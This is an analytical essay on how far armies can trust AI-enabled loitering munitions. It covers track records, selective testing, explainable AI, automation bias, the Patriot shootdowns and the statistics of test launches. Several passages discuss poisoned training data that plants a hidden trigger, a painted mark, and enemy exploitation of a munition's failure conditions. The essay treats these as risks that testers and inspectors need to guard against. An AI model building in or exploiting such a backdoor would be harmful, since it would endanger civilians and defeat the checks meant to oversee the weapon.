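A munition's average success rate can hide large differences between situations. It might succeed in 95 per cent of all its attacks but only half of those at dusk near farm buildings. An attack at dusk near a farm belongs to both groups, so it is unclear which figure the crew should use. Philosophers call this the generality problem. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes global reliability, across all or many of a process's uses, from local reliability, in situations like the one at hand. For a launch at dusk near a farm, the crew need the local figure, which may be based on very few tests.

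Relying on a record can also change the conditions that produced it. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to deny them that care would have removed the reason it was accurate. Similarly, a munition might have an excellent record because cautious crews launched it only over empty country. If a commander relied on that record to use the munition near villages, the record would no longer be good evidence.

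Clark and McLemore would trust AI only to do what its developers have trained it to do. For example, they say a robotic aircraft trained to cross open sky might put itself in extreme danger in crowded airspace. They want trained military operators, rather than the companies that sell the systems, to certify which missions a system is fit for.

The weapon may change even if the conditions stay the same. Retraining its network to stop it attacking tractors may alter thousands of parameters and make it worse at recognising buses. The old record is then evidence about the previous version. It may still be a useful guide to the new one if the change is small, but testers must check this, and how many new tests they need is a statistical question.

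Copies of a munition also share their faults. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers each misidentify a target one time in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. Over 1,000 attacks, they will make about ten mistakes, scattered across the front. Now suppose that 1,000 identical munitions always mistake one model of harvester for an armoured vehicle. If one search area in a hundred contains that harvester, on average over a year, the munitions could have the same error rate as the soldiers, but in harvest week most of them might attack farmers. Devitt expects people to demand far greater competence from an autonomous weapon than from a human operator because one error could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies.

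Enemies further weaken the case for trusting a weapon on its record, because they can choose the situations it faces. Devitt describes a tank crew who are about to fire at a building when their data feed shows civilians in front of it. The feed is usually reliable, but the enemy has secretly replaced it with a false one. Civilians really are there, so the crew's belief is true, and the feed's record seems to justify it, but they are right only by luck. A record based on ordinary inputs is poor evidence once an enemy controls the input. Even without access to the data, an enemy who learns that a munition fails on vehicles under a certain kind of netting can put that netting on every vehicle.

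Machines also fail in ways that no dog or person does. Wood observes that animals make mistakes through fear or frenzy, whereas an AI system may fail because of a programming error, electronic jamming or deliberately corrupted training data. A handler can learn to recognise a frightened dog, but a munition trained on corrupted data may show no sign of trouble until it attacks the wrong target.

Despite these limits, a long record is probably the best evidence anyone could have about an unchanged weapon used under its test conditions. It is certainly better than a persuasive account of why the weapon ought to work.

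### Two munitions with equal records

Suppose two companies each offer the army a loitering munition, and each munition has succeeded in 95 of 100 simulated attacks. Company A photographed vehicles in every season, logged where each picture came from, and ran its finished software through the set of 100 attacks once. Company B bought its pictures from a supplier that won't say where they came from. It then built forty versions of the software, tested each in 100 simulated attacks, and showed the army only the best result.

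Company B's score is weaker evidence. Imagine that each of its versions would really succeed only 90 per cent of the time. Any one version would then have about a 6 per cent chance of scoring 95 or more by luck. If luck affected each version separately, the chance that at least one of the forty would do so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.058)^{40} \approx 0.91$$

So a mediocre design would probably have produced the same impressive figure. Company A had only one attempt, which makes luck a much less likely explanation. The army couldn't learn of this difference from the scores, but it could by asking how each company developed and tested its software.

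Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, warns that developers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings. He argues that reliability depends both on the software's track record and on how people specified, coded, used and maintained it. He counts technical performance, good scientific practice and scrutiny by other people as evidence of reliability.

Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photographs and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. To check that the network had not just memorised the pictures, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. Durán argues that the original score still gives no reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of their face.

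He is right, but one can explain this without giving up on track records. The "criminal" photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted, so the network had a record of sorting one collection of pictures, not of finding criminals in the wider population. Likewise, a munition could have a perfect record of finding armoured vehicles but no record of telling whether their crews had surrendered.

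There is another reason to care about a weapon's origins. Suppose someone has tampered with the training pictures so that a munition will attack any vehicle with a particular painted mark. If no vehicle in the trials has that mark, a corrupted munition will score just as well as a sound one. Probability theory gives the effect of a test result on the odds that a weapon has a fault:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result if faulty})}{P(\text{result if sound})}$$

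Here the fraction equals 1, so the trials don't change the odds. If inspectors put the odds of tampering at 1 to 1,000 for company A, which logged its pictures, and 1 to 50 for company B, which could not trace them, they should keep those odds after the trials. The army has to rely on other evidence about faults that the trials cannot trigger, and the weapon's history is often the easiest to get.

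This history matters less as testing improves. Suppose the army tested company B's chosen version in 1,000 new attacks, in the terrain where it meant to use the weapon, and 950 succeeded. It would then be hard to defend preferring company A's munition because of its single run of 100, unless the army was worried about tampering or another fault that the trials could not reveal. A careful development process can also produce a bad weapon, and the army may have only the company's word that the process was careful. History matters most when the record is short, selective or remote from the intended use, and a new weapon's record is often all three.

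The army needs to know where the training pictures came from, how many versions the company tried and who ran the tests. This is knowledge of the weapon's design, but inspectors can get it even if no one can follow the network's arithmetic.

### The technical knowledge that handlers need

Wood asks for much the same knowledge, although he denies that trust requires transparency. He says handlers needn't know the mechanism behind each action, just as a dog handler needn't know what happens in the dog's brain. But he thinks their intuitions will be sound only if they know how developers trained the system, what data they used, what mistakes it made and how retraining might correct them. Without this knowledge, handlers won't know when the system is likely to err. A handler who knew that company B couldn't trace its pictures would have good reason to be wary.

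Besides accepting that prediction takes some technical knowledge, he concedes that such knowledge strengthens a familiar user's understanding of a system. He thinks handlers could plausibly use a system more reliably and responsibly if they could audit its processes for hidden mistakes, and that explanations might help those who already know it well. He also assumes that any weapon in use meets the demands of the law of war, and so is reliable and predictable enough for soldiers to control its effects. Someone has to establish this before a handler receives the weapon, so it cannot rest on the handler's familiarity with it.

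The part of Wood's claim that remains is still important. People can have good reason to trust a weapon even if nobody can trace how it turns an image into a decision to attack. He compares buying an AI system to buying a trained dog, which won't necessarily obey a new owner, so he proposes that handlers acquire the other knowledge they need by attending the training. But an army that buys munitions by the thousand can't send every operator to the developer's laboratory. Most would have to learn about the training from written records and from instructors who had been there.

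## Do explanations help operators trust a weapon to the right degree?

A crew can have good evidence about a weapon and still misjudge it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, could lead an operator to approve an attack on a tractor. An operator with algorithm aversion rejects the output even when it is more reliable than their own judgement, and could ignore a correct warning about approaching tanks. Supporters of explainable AI hope to reduce both errors by giving people reasons they can check. The evidence so far suggests that explanations are more useful to engineers than to crews in combat.

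### What an explanation shows

Suppose one version of the loitering munition sends its operator a picture of each target and waits for approval before it attacks, which makes it AI-enabled but not autonomous. Beside the picture is a confidence score, say 0.94 for "armoured vehicle", and a heat map colours the parts of the picture that contributed most to this score. To make the heat map, software can cover a small patch of the picture, run the network again and record how far the score falls. It repeats this for every patch and colours those that lowered the score most when covered. Other methods build a much simpler model that imitates the network, and present the simpler model's workings as the explanation.

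A heat map can expose some mistakes. If the colour covers the snow around a vehicle rather than the vehicle, the operator has good reason to doubt the label. But if a munition misclassifies a harvester as an armoured vehicle, its heat map will probably highlight the harvester, much as it would highlight a tank. The operator learns that the network responded to the vehicle and not to the field, and may approve the attack with more confidence.

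The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a similar objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the heat maps for one photograph of a dog look nearly the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

Rudin also objects to simple models that imitate a network. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the network. If it agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, then one explanation in ten is wrong, and the operator can't tell which. She would rather use models that people can follow, and she doubts that this usually reduces accuracy. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records, and harder to make for pictures from a moving drone.

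A confidence score has a different weakness, because it is just another output of the network. A score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance that an object is an armoured vehicle only if somebody has checked that about 94 in every 100 objects with that score are armoured vehicles. The check is valid only for similar conditions, and a harvester might also score 0.94 if the check didn't include any. A checked score is therefore closer to a track record than to an explanation.

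### Explanations in combat and in the workshop

The munition in the running example doesn't wait for approval. An explanation of its choice would reach the operator too late to matter, unless the operator also had a radio link for calling off the attack and enough time to use it.

In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), Wood argues that explanations mainly help the people who design weapons and trace their faults, and matter much less to those who use them in the field. He points out that many current autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that most military AI is simple enough to explain without special methods. For the systems that are opaque, he worries that an explanation may make crews think a weapon is unlikely to go wrong.

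Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers (2023), in *Performance or Explainability?*, describe another drawback, which is that making a system easier to explain may make it perform worse. The law of armed conflict gives armed forces reasons to want both. Farmers would be safer with a munition that attacked fewer tractors than with one that gave clearer reasons for attacking them. Rudin would reply that armed forces often don't have to choose between performance and explainability.

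More information on a screen can also make a situation harder to grasp. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice had caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot had shut off. The pilots then received so many alerts that they had great difficulty recognising that they were in a stall, even though the alerts included a stall warning.

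Engineers have more time than operators, and they can test an explanation instead of trusting it. Suppose they make heat maps for 5,000 test pictures and find that many of them centre on snow. They can check whether the network relies on snow by photographing the same tanks on bare ground. If the munition no longer recognises the tanks, the engineers have found a fault, even if the heat maps misrepresented the network's calculations. Investigators could do the same after an attack on a harvester. They could cover one part of the machine at a time in the munition's recorded picture, and perhaps discover that the munition had mistaken the unloading pipe for a gun barrel. They could then warn every other crew before the next harvest.

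This is the strongest argument for explainable AI in weapons, and it requires most of the work to be done before launch. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the US advocacy group ARI, similarly treats opacity and brittleness (a tendency to fail in unusual or ambiguous situations) as design problems rather than operator problems. It argues that the conditions for overseeing a weapon are largely fixed by the time a crew receives it.

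### Experiments with explanations

More trust is an improvement only where people trusted the system too little. Writers often claim that explanations increase trust, as Cools and Maathuis (2024) do in *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 works on autonomous weapons, most of them position papers or other reviews. They also warn that soldiers may trust a weapon too much.

Drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to question a system's outputs and verify them independently. They add that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

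In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, one of the larger controlled studies, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A sound AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps to explain its predictions. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The biased models' heat maps highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, which ought to have warned the clinicians, but most of the harm remained.

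Explanations helped more in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Across five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Highlighting the suggested route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer when the mazes were hard, because they could follow the line and see where it hit a wall. It made little difference when the mazes were easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easier.

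A highlighted route shows everything needed to check the answer, but an operator looking at a heat map over a blurred vehicle at dusk still has to work out what the vehicle is. If the munition instead displayed the vehicle beside pictures of the tanks and harvesters it most resembled, a trained operator might catch a misidentification, given a few seconds and a clear enough image.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

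Knowing more about AI in general might also help operators trust a weapon to the right degree. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

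Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. People seem to become more ready to defer to a machine when they know a little about AI, but less ready when they know a lot.

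This is weaker support for technical education than it looks. The curve shows how often people deferred to the advice, including when the advice was right. Its upper end also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The appendix has some better evidence. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI were right about half the time when they changed their answers after AI advice, while those with a lot were right nearly 70 per cent of the time.

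Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. After adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent.

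The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but that may not be why they did better. In the same analysis, background in AI had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the public in military training and nationality, and they took part three years later.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about

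$$236 \times 5 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 524$$

such trials in all. The analysis has 516. It therefore seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, many of the supposed rejections came from cadets who were already right and had nothing to change.

A sentence about an algorithm's testing changed how much cadets relied on it, even though nobody had explained to them how it worked. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing, whereas the matched public sample changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. The well-tested source was no more likely to be right in this experiment, because the researchers had assigned correct answers at random, but outside a laboratory it usually would be.

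### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had been following its rules for self-defence and that the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had appeared to be working to the Tornado's crew, and that the ministry also blamed the Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and training.

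John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, studied what went wrong. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, which was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft, and the Army originally advised against using the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was very pleased with the results. Over the following years, the Army put less experienced crews on the system and trained them less.

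The skies over Iraq in 2003 were very different from Safeguard's. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of fighting, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If a battery network mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise about 41 false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so roughly four alarms in five would be false. A crew who knew only that the system correctly identified about 99.9 per cent of aircraft would trust its alarms far too much.

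The crews knew their procedures well, but they lacked a sense of when the system was likely to be wrong. The Army's inquiry criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills", and Hawley says they had learned to trust the system without question. Hawley had described the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a member of the inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

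After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put their launchers on standby so that someone could check before the system fired. The system shot down the US Navy F/A-18 under this arrangement. Radar interference had produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready". He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

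Clark and McLemore note that the shootdowns stopped once an operator had to give the order to fire. But Hawley's account gives little reason to credit the operators, because the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and no further ballistic missiles arrived to test the new arrangement.

An on-screen explanation might not have saved either aircraft. A faithful one would have correctly shown that the Tornado met the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but the criteria themselves were at fault. In the second case, it would have described the speed and path of a missile that didn't exist. The crews needed to know three facts about the design, each short enough to state in a sentence: friendly jets could meet the criteria, interference could create false tracks, and "ready" meant "fire".

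An earlier Patriot failure, in 1991, supports the same conclusion. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how the system tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Crews could have worked around the problem without understanding the arithmetic behind it if someone had told them how often to restart.

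After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added checks before firing, included similar incidents in its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that training had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became experts. In tests of new software, similar errors recurred, especially when events did not follow the script.

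### Aegis and the opposite error

Like Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire without a human order. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two to show how organisations shape trust in similar machines. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warns that the identification equipment may be malfunctioning, and advises sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a doubtful contact.

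Relying on human judgement has dangers too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a climbing civilian airliner. But the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time and expected an attack, reported a descending military aircraft. They did not take in the correct information in front of them, and could easily have missed a written explanation on the same screen.

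The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show which service's approach is safer, because the Army and the Navy faced different threats and there were only a few disasters to compare. The manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned.

### From air defence to learned software

Patriot's crews could have learned its classification criteria, because people had written them down. Hawley thinks operators often need such deep knowledge, including how a system's algorithms determine its actions, to step in at the right moment. A neural network may have no criteria to learn, so its operators may be able to learn only where it has failed in tests and perhaps what engineers suspect caused the failures.

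The operator of an autonomous munition also faces a different decision from the people in these studies. A cadet or clinician judges one suggestion about one picture, and a Patriot crew could at least try to stop an attack. The munition's operator must decide before launch whether to trust all the choices it may make over the next hour, about vehicles that neither the operator nor the munition's sensors have detected yet. Neither of the aircraft experiments included explanations, and the medical experiment had no enemy trying to deceive the software.

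A closer test would give trained crews a simulated munition with known faults and ask them, before each mission, whether to launch it. One group would see heat maps from the munition's earlier attacks, a second would see a short list of conditions in which it had failed, and a third would see only its overall success rate. If the second group made the best decisions, armed forces would do better to spend money on finding a weapon's faults than on displays that explain its behavior.

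## How much testing shows that a weapon is reliable?

Each test launch of a loitering munition destroys it, so an army will want to know how few launches are enough. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) traces the basic method for calculating this to engineers at Western Electric and Bell Telephone, who developed it in the 1920s to decide from a small sample whether to accept a shipment of parts. For an autonomous weapon, the method gives only a minimum number of launches, because it relies on assumptions that tend not to hold in war. Knowing how the makers designed and trained the weapon can reduce the number needed, but only as far as the testers can justify the confidence they had in the weapon before testing.

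### The zero-failure formula

Let $R$ be the munition's reliability, here the probability that a launch succeeds. If launches are independent, the probability that $n$ in a row succeed is $R^n$. A munition with a reliability of 90 per cent would get through ten launches without a failure about 35 per cent of the time, so ten clean launches are only weak evidence that a munition is more reliable than that.

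Testers first choose the reliability $R$ they want to show and the confidence $C$ they want to have in the result. They then need enough launches that a munition less reliable than $R$ would have at most a $1 - C$ chance of a clean record:

$$R^n \le 1 - C$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln R$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(R)}$$

To show 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, the army needs 299 launches without a failure, because $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 = -2.996 / -0.01005 \approx 298.1$.

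| Reliability to be shown | Clean launches at 80% confidence | Clean launches at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,995 |

Showing that a weapon fails a tenth as often takes about ten times as many launches. If each munition cost $50,000, the army would spend about $15 million on munitions to show 99 per cent reliability and about $150 million to show 99.9 per cent. Benedict faced the same problem with single-use explosive parts. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability would have required testing about 1,200 of each part, even at 70 per cent confidence, which he thought too expensive in many cases.

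The 95 per cent confidence figure means that a munition less than 99 per cent reliable would produce such a good record at most one time in 20. People easily misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the munition is at least 99 per cent reliable.

The test can also allow one failure. The probability of at most one failure in $n$ launches is $R^n + n(1-R)R^{n-1}$, and for the same reliability and confidence this requires 473 launches. Testers have to choose the rule before they start. If they planned 299 launches but extended the test to 473 whenever they had one failure, a munition with a reliability of exactly 99 per cent would have about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, rather than 5 per cent.

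A strict test also rejects good weapons. A munition with a reliability of 99.5 per cent, which means half the permitted failure rate, would get through 299 launches without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, calls the chance of rejecting a good system "producer risk" and the chance of accepting a bad one "consumer risk". In one of its examples, a vehicle test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a producer risk of 58 per cent. Allowing five failures takes 18,550 miles and reduces the producer risk to 32 per cent, while the consumer risk stays at 10 per cent. How much reliability to demand is a separate question that depends on what a failure would do.

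### What counts as a failure

A munition can fail by missing a tank or by attacking a tractor. If the test range contains only tanks, 299 clean launches provide no evidence about tractors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a similar problem in software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. The software may intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. The paper finds that records that don't distinguish these errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

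The unit of testing matters too. Suppose a typical search area contains 40 civilian vehicles. For 99 searches in 100 to end without an attack on any of them, the munition can afford to attack only about one in every 4,000 civilian vehicles it sees:

$$(1 - 0.00025)^{40} \approx 0.99$$

A manufacturer could advertise that its software correctly rejects 99.9 per cent of civilian vehicles, yet the munition would attack a civilian vehicle in about 4 per cent of searches.

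### How war breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that launches are independent, that they resemble the weapon's use in war, and that the weapon doesn't change.

Launches on the same afternoon share light, weather and ground. If testers made 300 launches, ten on each of 30 afternoons, and each afternoon's conditions determined the outcome of all ten, they would have only 30 independent trials. A record with no failures would then show a reliability of about 90 per cent rather than 99. The problem is worse in war because units often launch many munitions at once over the same battlefield.

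If tests may not be independent, a longer run of successes can justify less confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75 per cent sure, before testing, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and who needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, each success adds confidence. If the assessor has some doubt about their independence, the lowest confidence that the assessor could justify rises at first and then falls as the successes continue. An unbroken run of successes could mean that the system is excellent, but it could also mean that the tests were too easy or that the testers were missing failures. In some of Salako and Zhao's cases, a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none. Testers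 could check whether they are missing failures by launching a few munitions with known faults and seeing whether the range records their failures.

Tests also need to resemble war, and an army might use the munition in open country by day, in open country at dusk, in rain, in snow, over farmland and near villages. Showing 99 per cent reliability in each of these six conditions takes $6 \times 299 = 1{,}794$ launches without a failure. If the army spread only 299 launches across them, each condition would get about 50, and 50 launches without a failure at dusk show only about 94 per cent reliability at dusk. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there was no known way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is for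 software.

An enemy will also choose conditions to make the munition fail. If a kind of netting that defeats it appears in only one test launch in 200, the army's figure of 99 per cent no longer applies once the enemy puts that netting on every vehicle. It's worth hiring a team to play the enemy and look for such weaknesses. But if the team tries 299 times to defeat the munition and fails each time, testers can't put those attempts into the formula, because they aren't a random sample of what the real enemy will try.

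Finally, armies update their weapons, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction could make a program. If the army updated its munition every month and repeated the tests each time, it would use up $12 \times 299 = 3{,}588$ munitions a year in a single condition. Running the new software on recordings from earlier launches is much cheaper and shows where its decisions have changed. It can't fully replace test flights, because a different decision early in a flight would have taken the munition somewhere else and given it different pictures.

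Reducing either of the last two problems makes the other worse. If the army leaves the software unchanged, the enemy has time to learn its weaknesses, but if the army changes it, the old test results become less relevant.

### Faults that every copy shares

Testing more copies of a munition is a good way to find differences between them, such as a loose wire or a cracked lens. It doesn't produce more samples of the software, because every copy runs the same program. Each launch tests how that program responds to another situation. Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a fault in this shared program could make large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces at the same time.

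One might try to solve this by installing two networks, trained by different companies, and letting the munition attack only if both recognise an armoured vehicle. If each network mistakes one tractor in 100 for an armoured vehicle, and their mistakes are independent, both will misidentify one tractor in 10,000. Testers could check each network separately with a few hundred pictures and multiply the two error rates.

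But different programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program, then ran them all on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, report that several versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose one tractor in 50 is hard to recognise, perhaps because it has a long pipe on top. Each network is wrong about half of these tractors, at random, and right about all the others. Each still makes one mistake in 100, but the probability that both are wrong is

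$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{200}$$

This is 50 times what the figure would be if the two networks' mistakes were independent. The second network halves the number of mistakes, but the army can measure this benefit only by testing the two networks together.

### What design knowledge adds

The formula does not include anything the army knows before the first launch. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge through a prior, a probability distribution that represents someone's beliefs about the failure rate before the trials. The trial results then update the prior.

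A simple choice for the failure rate $p$ is the distribution Beta(1, $b$), whose density is $b(1-p)^{b-1}$. A larger $b$ means a stronger belief that failures are rare. After $n$ clean launches, the distribution becomes Beta(1, $b + n$), and the probability that the munition fails at most once in 100 launches is

$$P(p \le 0.01) = 1 - 0.99^{\,b+n}$$

This reaches 95 per cent when $b + n$ is at least 299, so the army needs $299 - b$ launches without a failure. With $b = 1$, every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, and the army saves one launch. Benedict also found that this assumption made hardly any difference. With $b = 200$, the army needs 99 launches.

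The prior therefore carries as much weight as 200 launches without a failure, none of which took place. Someone who holds it expects about one failure in 200 launches. Before any testing, they are 87 per cent sure that the munition meets the standard of one failure in 100, and they think there is less than a 2 per cent chance that it fails more than once in 50.

Few people have such precise beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a distribution for mathematical convenience can add unjustified assumptions, which can strongly affect the conclusion when failures are rare. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a limited statement, such as "I am 80 per cent sure that the munition fails at most once in 1,000 launches". It then uses the distribution that gives the most pessimistic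 result among all those that fit the statement.

For a clean record, the worst case is that the failure rate is either exactly the stated one in 1,000 or only just above the permitted one in 100. The odds that the munition is good enough are then

$$\text{odds after} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^n$$

Reaching a probability of 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 173 clean launches. Someone who was only 50 per cent sure at the start would need 326, more than the 299 required by the ordinary formula. The two methods define confidence differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an army with a weak prior evidently has little reason to cut its tests.

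### Justifying the prior

A manufacturer's past success is one possible justification. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a good enough product in all $n$ of its previous uses. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After six successes out of six, this is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent, almost exactly the 87 per cent that the prior with $b = 200$ assumes. But few companies have produced six comparable autonomous munitions, and the army would have to know that all six met the standard. Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that anyone can measure how similar a new software product is to earlier ones. Even a perfect record of meeting the standard would support only the 87 per cent figure, not the rest of the prior distribution.

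Getting a prior from general signs of good development is harder still. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from facts such as a program's structure or how quickly its developers found defects, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Simple parts of the weapon offer a better justification. Zhao and colleagues note that self-driving cars usually have separate safety systems, which may not need machine learning and which engineers can check by established methods. The munition could similarly have a short, hand-written program that blocks any attack outside the marked area. Engineers could examine the program line by line and test its navigation. They might then have good reason to expect very few attacks outside the area, but they would learn nothing about how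 often the munition would attack tractors inside it.

Earlier tests can also support a prior. DOT&E gives an example in which prior information reduces a test from 7,780 miles to 2,940, with one failure allowed in each case. However, it warns testers not to simply pool data from different tests, because the conditions may have differed. Testers also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they chose $b = 200$ because of the manufacturer's 200 clean launches, those launches can't be among the 99 that the army still needs.

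Design knowledge may be most useful for choosing which test launches to make. If the munition always fails in snow, and each of the 299 planned launches has a 1 in 200 chance of taking place in snow, there is about a 22 per cent chance that none of them does and the fault stays hidden. An inspector who noticed that the training pictures included no snow could ask for one launch in snow, which would expose the fault. The inspector wouldn't need to estimate the fault's probability first.

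### The limits of testing

Testing becomes impractical at the levels of reliability that some civilian systems need. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A commander who has seen 299 test launches without a failure, and has no other information, should expect only about an even chance that the next 299 launches, in war, will all succeed.

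Testing many copies at once still takes too long. For a system meant to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies would run for about 114 years, on average, before one failed.

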